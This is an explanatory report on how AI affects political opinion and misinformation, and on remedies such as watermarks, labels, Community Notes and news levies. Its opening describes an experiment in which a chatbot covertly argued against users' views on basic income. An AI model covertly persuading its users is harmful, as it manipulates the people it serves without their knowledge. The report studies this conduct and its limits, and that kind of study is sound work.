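The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

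1. One group used a version that argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
2. Another group used an ordinary version throughout.
3. The last group used the ordinary version and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, support changed by 1 percentage point with covert argument and by 21 with the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so covert argument may have had no effect on the vote.

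One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

Rarity can't explain the whole difference, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only those who heard it, its effect on them was about

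0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People likely to hear the argument more often received more than twice as many mentions as those likely to hear it least, but changed their views no more. A passing remark is also a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

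Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the study. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting larger effects would have to persuade more obviously and would risk losing customers.

A determined company could still shift opinion more than this experiment did. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train the model to persuade, although such training had increased persuasion in the British experiments. But they also made it easier to change people's minds by paying them to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Opinions on abortion or a presidential race would probably be harder to change.

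### Why effects shrink outside an experiment

The effect of persuasive conversations on the public as a whole depends on three quantities:

average effect = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Paid experiments reach all their participants and usually measure opinions immediately, before the effect can fade. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. If a campaign instead persuaded 5% of voters to discuss a candidate with its chatbot a month before an election, and 40% of that effect lasted until the vote, the average change across all voters would be about 0.08 points (0.05 × 4 × 0.4).

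Attention is probably the hardest of these to get. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that Rand considers it hard to get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all. In late September 2026, about one in 10,000 US conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation. But Anthropic's figures for Election Day showed that interest rose sharply close to the vote, so people may be most open to a chatbot's influence in the final days, when the effect has the least time to fade.

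Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up to the study that tested debaters, a median of ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

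About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months. Almost none would have remained if people lost 60% of it every month, so some of the change seems to last. The two figures come from different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a permanent chatbot companion could matter more than a single campaign conversation.

In most experiments only one side has a chance to persuade, whereas in an election someone who hears an argument for a tax cut will probably also hear one against it. If both sides have good persuaders, the effect on opinion depends on the difference between them. An AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, much less than its effect on people who heard nobody else. The advantage would be greatest in a local contest where one campaign can afford a persuasive system and nobody argues for the other side.

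### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) predicted in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI would have at best modest effects on misinformation. They argue that demand limits its spread more than supply does. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of active, often strongly partisan people consumed most of them because they sought them out, so most additional false articles would go unread.

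Simon and colleagues make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would not see better-made falsehoods either. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, every article has the same influence, and AI makes each reliable article 1% more convincing. AI would have to make the false one 50% more convincing to cancel the benefit. Simon and colleagues estimate that the improvement in false content would have to be 20 to 100 times as large as the improvement in reliable content.

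That calculation gives every article equal weight, but one false story about a vaccine can do more harm than 50 accurate football reports can offset.

The same skeptics doubt that personal targeting adds much, partly because AI makes messages easier to write but doesn't make it easier to get people to read them. The later experiments strongly support this doubt, since personal information added only about 5% to the models' persuasive effect. This is less certain for AI companions, because a chatbot that has talked with someone for years may have more useful information about them than those models had.

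In their 2025 essay, Simon and Altay add that mass persuasion has always been difficult. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact. They also point out that even long-term romantic partners seldom persuade each other to change their political views.

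*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But if those advertisements have little effect, a model could outperform them and still change few people's opinions.

The argument about demand works best for falsehoods that people have to seek out. It doesn't apply to a voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date, because that voter wanted the truth. The 2023 paper largely sets such errors aside. Simon and Altay later compared them to inaccurate remarks from friends and family, which people usually handle well. That comparison seems too generous, because a chatbot, unlike a friend, can give thousands of people the same wrong date.

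### What happened in 2024

The 2024 elections were an early test of these predictions. In a commentary for the Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, including in the UK and France. Motyl and Gurley observe in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that much of the year's most influential election material showed real events and was not AI-generated.

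In the US, 47% of voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. This is consistent with the claim that most people see little misinformation, because voters may be wrong about which content was AI-generated, and an AI image can be an obvious joke.

The 2024 campaigns also did not properly test AI targeting. According to a report by a Democratic-aligned group, cited by Simon and Altay, most campaign teams used AI for routine work such as drafting emails and organizing events. If campaigns hardly used AI to personalize messages, it could not have swung many votes that way.

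Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did not happen, but say there are too few data for firm conclusions. Researchers can't detect a half-point shift caused by AI from an election result, because the economy, the candidates and ordinary advertising also move votes. The 2024 elections are good evidence against predictions of disaster, but only weak evidence about effects small enough to matter only in a close race.

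### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI much more in 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One ad showed a fabricated scene in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, was amused by cards with slogans such as "Death to America".

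The argument about demand doesn't account for this spending. Campaigns pay to show advertisements to people who never asked for them, so a fabricated scene can reach a large audience that wasn't looking for it. But the field experiments on ordinary advertising suggest that most of these ads changed few votes, unless fabricated scenes work much better than the attack ads they replaced. As of early December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an analysis of AI's effect on the results.

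Foreign operators have also reached readers through established outlets, which skeptics say people rely on. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operators used ChatGPT to write copy good enough for legitimate publications to print. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. Its audience may have been small, but readers of those outlets could see the stories without visiting a disreputable website.

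In tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, between February and August 2026, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

### Damage that votes would not show

AI could leave voters less able to agree on what happened in an election even if it doesn't change the result. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes. Politicians could then benefit by dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

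Simon and Altay reply that people judge a video largely by who published it. They expect audiences to rely more on sources they already trust, and say there is little evidence of widespread doubt so far. But they also cite a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find all types of media less credible, even after they learned that the content was fake. The field experiment on AI misinformation that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite supports both sides, since trust in news fell but demand for the most trusted outlets rose.

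The skeptics' own evidence shows why general suspicion could do more harm than good if misinformation is as rare as they say. They cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news. Suppose that 98 of every 100 stories a person sees are true, and worry about AI makes that person 5 percentage points more likely to reject any story. Of every 100 stories, they will reject 4.9 more true ones and only 0.1 more false ones.

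Shared standards could also weaken without any change in votes. Much of the AI material in the 2026 campaign carried no disclosure. If campaigns face no consequences for showing an opponent doing something that never happened, others have reason to copy them. The $137 million is better evidence of this change in campaigning than of a change in public opinion. To measure the effect on trust, researchers could show similar groups of voters the same genuine videos before and after several campaigns. If more people called the videos fake each time, AI would have damaged public knowledge.

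## Which remedies work, and do they change the incentives?

A good remedy would have evidence from trials that it changes what people believe or share, and would also change what publishers, platforms or AI companies earn. Few remedies in use today meet both conditions. Corrections and short warnings modestly reduce belief in false content but do not affect the income it generates. Rules about payment could change that income, but researchers have hardly tested them.

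### How marks work and how they fail

The simplest remedy is a visible label telling people that AI made or altered something. Anyone can crop a label out of a picture, so AI companies also use marks that software can read.

A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, and picks one using a random number. In a watermarked model, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes this method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

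Suppose a passage contains 200 choices between two equally good words. A person's text will match the key about 100 times by chance, while watermarked text matches all 200 times. If editing spoils half the choices, the watermarked text still matches about 150 times, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a billion passages. With only 10 choices, the same editing leaves seven or eight matches, and about one human-written passage in 18 has at least eight by chance.

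The watermark is weak in short passages, and in computer code and factual statements, where often only one word will do. A complete rewrite removes it. A match shows that Claude probably handled the text, but Claude may only have translated it. Some critics argue that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

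Each company has its own key, so a fact-checker needs a separate detector for each company's models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's detector is open only to selected organizations, such as regulators, newsrooms and independent researchers, so ordinary readers can't use it.

Many companies use an open provenance standard called C2PA for images and other files. A camera or AI program attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it cryptographically. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record doesn't show whether a picture is real. These records are more useful to a photographer who wants to prove that footage is real than to someone trying to expose a forger, because the forger can remove them.

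### The rules in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains the main duties. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people are told they are talking to AI, and companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes they make with it. They must also disclose AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

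The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of these duties unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. Jarovsky reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this grace period has expired and that companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

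Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. More than 180 organizations had signed it by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Ropes & Gray warns in *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) that they may interpret the rules differently. That favors large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and detection tools over many more customers. The law allows smaller companies some leniency in fines, but they still have to build or buy the marks.

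China's labeling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes explicit labels that people can see and implicit labels stored in the file's data. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Those totals include violent and vulgar material as well as false information, and they don't show whether people were better informed as a result.

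China's system also shows why some people fear state control over speech. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by Yu Yonghe, an official at the country's internet regulator, who presents labeling as a way to establish both whether AI made content and who generated it. A government that can trace authors and order the removal of "false information" can use both powers against accurate reports that embarrass it. Marks don't have to identify users, though. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could reveal a person, an organization or a conversation.

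### Would a label make cheap content less profitable?

One expert whom Uuk quotes says engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. If so, labels could reduce what content farms earn. But these sites can stay profitable with far fewer views. In the earlier example, 1,000 pages cost $50 to make and bring in $250 from an average of 50 views each. If labels halved the views, the owner would still make a profit of $75. Views would have to fall by 80% for the owner to only break even.

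Many site owners may not have to label their AI-written pages. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that the EU's duty to disclose AI-written text covers only a defined list of topics, and that human review lifts the duty only if it is genuine and documented. The rule may therefore not apply to a page of invented celebrity gossip, or to an accurate article that an editor checked.

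Machine-readable marks could have a larger effect if advertising companies used them to stop buying space on unreviewed AI pages. Article 50 doesn't require this, and doing so would also take money from accurate pages written with AI help, because the marks only show how a page was made. Advertisers who want to support good information need to know whether anyone checked the page.

### Warnings before, corrections after

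In a 2026 report, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled experiments on AI-generated misinformation. The panel's report covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026). Giving people corrective information before they saw false content was the most consistent countermeasure. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied widely.

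In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, say that useful information includes short explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. They estimate that this information reduces credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve and half of readers would otherwise have believed a false article, a shift of that size would leave 33% to 43% believing it. A badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

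Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions, and used fixed passages of text. People in a paid study will probably give a warning more attention than people scrolling through a feed.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports less encouraging results from two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A warning reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article afterward reduced its influence, but only a warning and a correction together removed it entirely. These results may differ from the panel's partly because a person can find an article less credible and still be influenced by it.

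Warnings can also make people reject true stories. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterward, people judged more news to be false but were no better at telling true from false. Since most news that people see is true, such suspicion can leave them worse informed. A trial that measures only belief in false stories would not detect this harm.

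Neither kind of message changes what a publisher earns unless it also costs the publisher readers or advertising.

### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of X, is meant to solve part of this problem by having users write corrections and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to group A and 20 to group B, and all of them rate two notes on a post attacking a group A politician.

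| Note | Group A: helpful | Group B: helpful | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the author a habitual liar | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% |
| Links to the photo's original date | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 65% |

A simple vote would choose the insult because group A is larger. X's basic formula instead separates a note's appeal to one side from its appeal to everyone:

predicted rating = *b* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*.

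Here *b* is the average rating of all notes, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, and *s* is the note's slant. The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their party.

Let *b* be 0.2, *g* be zero, and *v* be 1 for group A and −1 for group B. For the insult, 0.2 + *h* + *s* must equal 0.9 for group A, and 0.2 + *h* − *s* must equal 0.1 for group B, which gives *h* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.40. For the note with the date, *h* is 0.45 and *s* is zero. X has used a threshold of 0.40 for *h*, so only the note with the date would appear.

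However, a false note can pass if both groups share a misconception, and an accurate correction will stay hidden if one group refuses to accept it. The method will probably work better for an old photograph passed off as new than for a dispute over what causes crime.

### Effective notes that arrive late

*Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Notes cut reposts made after they appeared by about 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 11%. The two figures are consistent if about three-quarters of reposts happen before the note appears, because 46% of the remaining quarter is 11.5%.

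Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied the program as a whole in an earlier paper, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* They found no evidence that the roll-out reduced engagement, and suggested that notes came too late to reduce the early spread. The studies agree that a visible note helps and that speed matters.

The other weakness is coverage. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group often critical of X, examined 283 misleading election posts for which users had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, X did not show a note to all users. Agreement is hardest to reach on a contested election, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for other subjects.

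AI may help with both problems. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to combine several people's proposed notes into one, and software to predict which version a varied group of raters would find helpful. People preferred the result to the best existing note about 75% of the time. This method can't help with a post if nobody has proposed a note for it. In July 2025 X began a pilot that let AI programs propose notes, while people continued to rate them. AI can draft a note within seconds, but the note still has to wait for raters, and many more drafts could leave fewer raters for each.

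In October 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, also announced that authors would receive no share of advertising revenue for posts that a note had corrected. In principle, this makes Community Notes one of the few remedies to pass both tests. But the penalty depends on how many false posts receive notes. If notes appear on only 26% of an author's false posts and all of those posts earn the same, the author keeps 74% of the income from them.

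Platforms could use agreement between opponents to rank whole feeds instead of just notes. Reranking experiments suggest that making feeds less hostile need not reduce engagement much, but a platform that earns money from the time users spend on it would still have little reason to accept even a small reduction.

### Changing who gets paid

The rules most relevant to incentives concern the money AI companies and search engines make from other people's reporting. In *United States v. Google*, a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive distribution deals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Google has appealed.

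More competition would give readers alternatives, but it might not help publishers. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, competing AI firms may leave publishers with less than a single dominant firm would. A successful competition case can therefore still leave reporting unfunded.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI summaries. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of these summaries. Google now offers an opt-out, but few publishers have used it, because a publisher gains little by opting out alone. Collective bargaining would address that problem better than an individual right to opt out.

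*Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) describes further options for governments, including subsidies for news, levies to fund it, and requirements that AI products link to their sources or make them visible. When the paper appeared in June, no major jurisdiction had settled the rules on using published work to train AI and produce its answers.

A duty to link may bring publishers little money, since links inside Google's AI summaries produced about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A levy would pay for reporting even if nobody clicked the links. A levy of 10 cents a month on each of 50 million users would raise $60 million a year, enough to employ 600 reporters at $100,000 each. But somebody would have to decide which newsrooms qualify, and a government that controls the list can reward friendly ones. A fund could reduce this risk by letting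 readers direct the money, or by paying for countable work, such as attending council meetings, regardless of what the reporter concludes.

Licensing deals mostly benefit large publishers, so money aimed at small newsrooms would probably produce more reporting that nobody else does, but also require more administration.

### AI that helps people check claims

Some researchers want to use AI itself to improve public reasoning. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, argues that current models are already good enough for many useful tools that nobody has built. It predicts that as AI takes over more of the development work, building them will become easy for anyone with enough computing power. The harder problems will be persuading people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate where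 the truth is hard to verify.

People may also come to trust a mediocre or biased fact-checking tool because others use it and it recommends itself over its rivals, which makes it hard to replace. Forethought therefore proposes systems that outsiders can audit. It also suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money could focus on publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which is cheaper than building their own.

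Besides the tool that helped Wikipedia editors find contradictions, at least one other remedy has had a promising trial. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model help groups of British people discuss divisive issues. The model read each person's opinion, drafted a statement the group might share, and revised it after criticism. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

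That result shows that AI can help people find common ground, but a group can agree on a statement that is wrong.

### Testing a tool when people dispute the answer

Forecasting is the easiest case because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers can train a model only on text from before a certain date, then score its predictions of later events. On questions with known answers, they can also penalize wrong guesses so that a tool scores better by expressing uncertainty.

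No answer key exists for whether a city should cap rents. Part of the question is factual, such as what happened to construction in cities that tried it, and experts may dispute even that. The rest depends on how much someone values low rents for current tenants over new homes for others. If developers train a tool on users' ratings, it may learn to produce arguments that feel clarifying. Forethought points out that people are poor judges in the moment of whether an argument has clarified an issue, so the training could reward persuasion instead of accuracy.

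Testers can get partial evidence in other ways. They could plant errors in documents and count how many errors people find with and without the tool. They could ask the same question with the political parties swapped and see whether the standard of evidence changes. They could have experts on both sides judge whether the tool stated their argument fairly. A tool could pass all three tests and still weigh the evidence badly, and good results on easy factual questions would be weak evidence of how well it handles the disputed ones, for which people most want help.

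Marchal and colleagues want AI systems that supply knowledge to be falsifiable, meaning that others can test their claims. In the rent example, a tool could list the studies behind its answer and the finding that would change it. A critic could then challenge one step without first settling the whole dispute.

### Preparing for the errors that get through

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations, so they urge institutional reform. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will speed up checking a formula much sooner than it settles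 an argument about rents, and institutions will still need people to settle such arguments.

For public information, resilience means limiting the damage after a false claim gets past every filter. An election office can extend a deadline when many voters have received the wrong date, and a court can let someone reopen a case whose decision relied on invented rulings, without paying for a full appeal. These measures work whether the error came from a chatbot, a forger or a clerk's mistake. They also give no one the power to decide in advance what people may say.

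Spare staff for checking are hard to fund. A newspaper, court or election office that keeps them looks wasteful in years when little goes wrong, and most of the benefit goes to people who never learn that an error nearly reached them. Governments could run drills to test the value of this spending, planting harmless errors in some offices' records and measuring how long each office takes to find and correct them.
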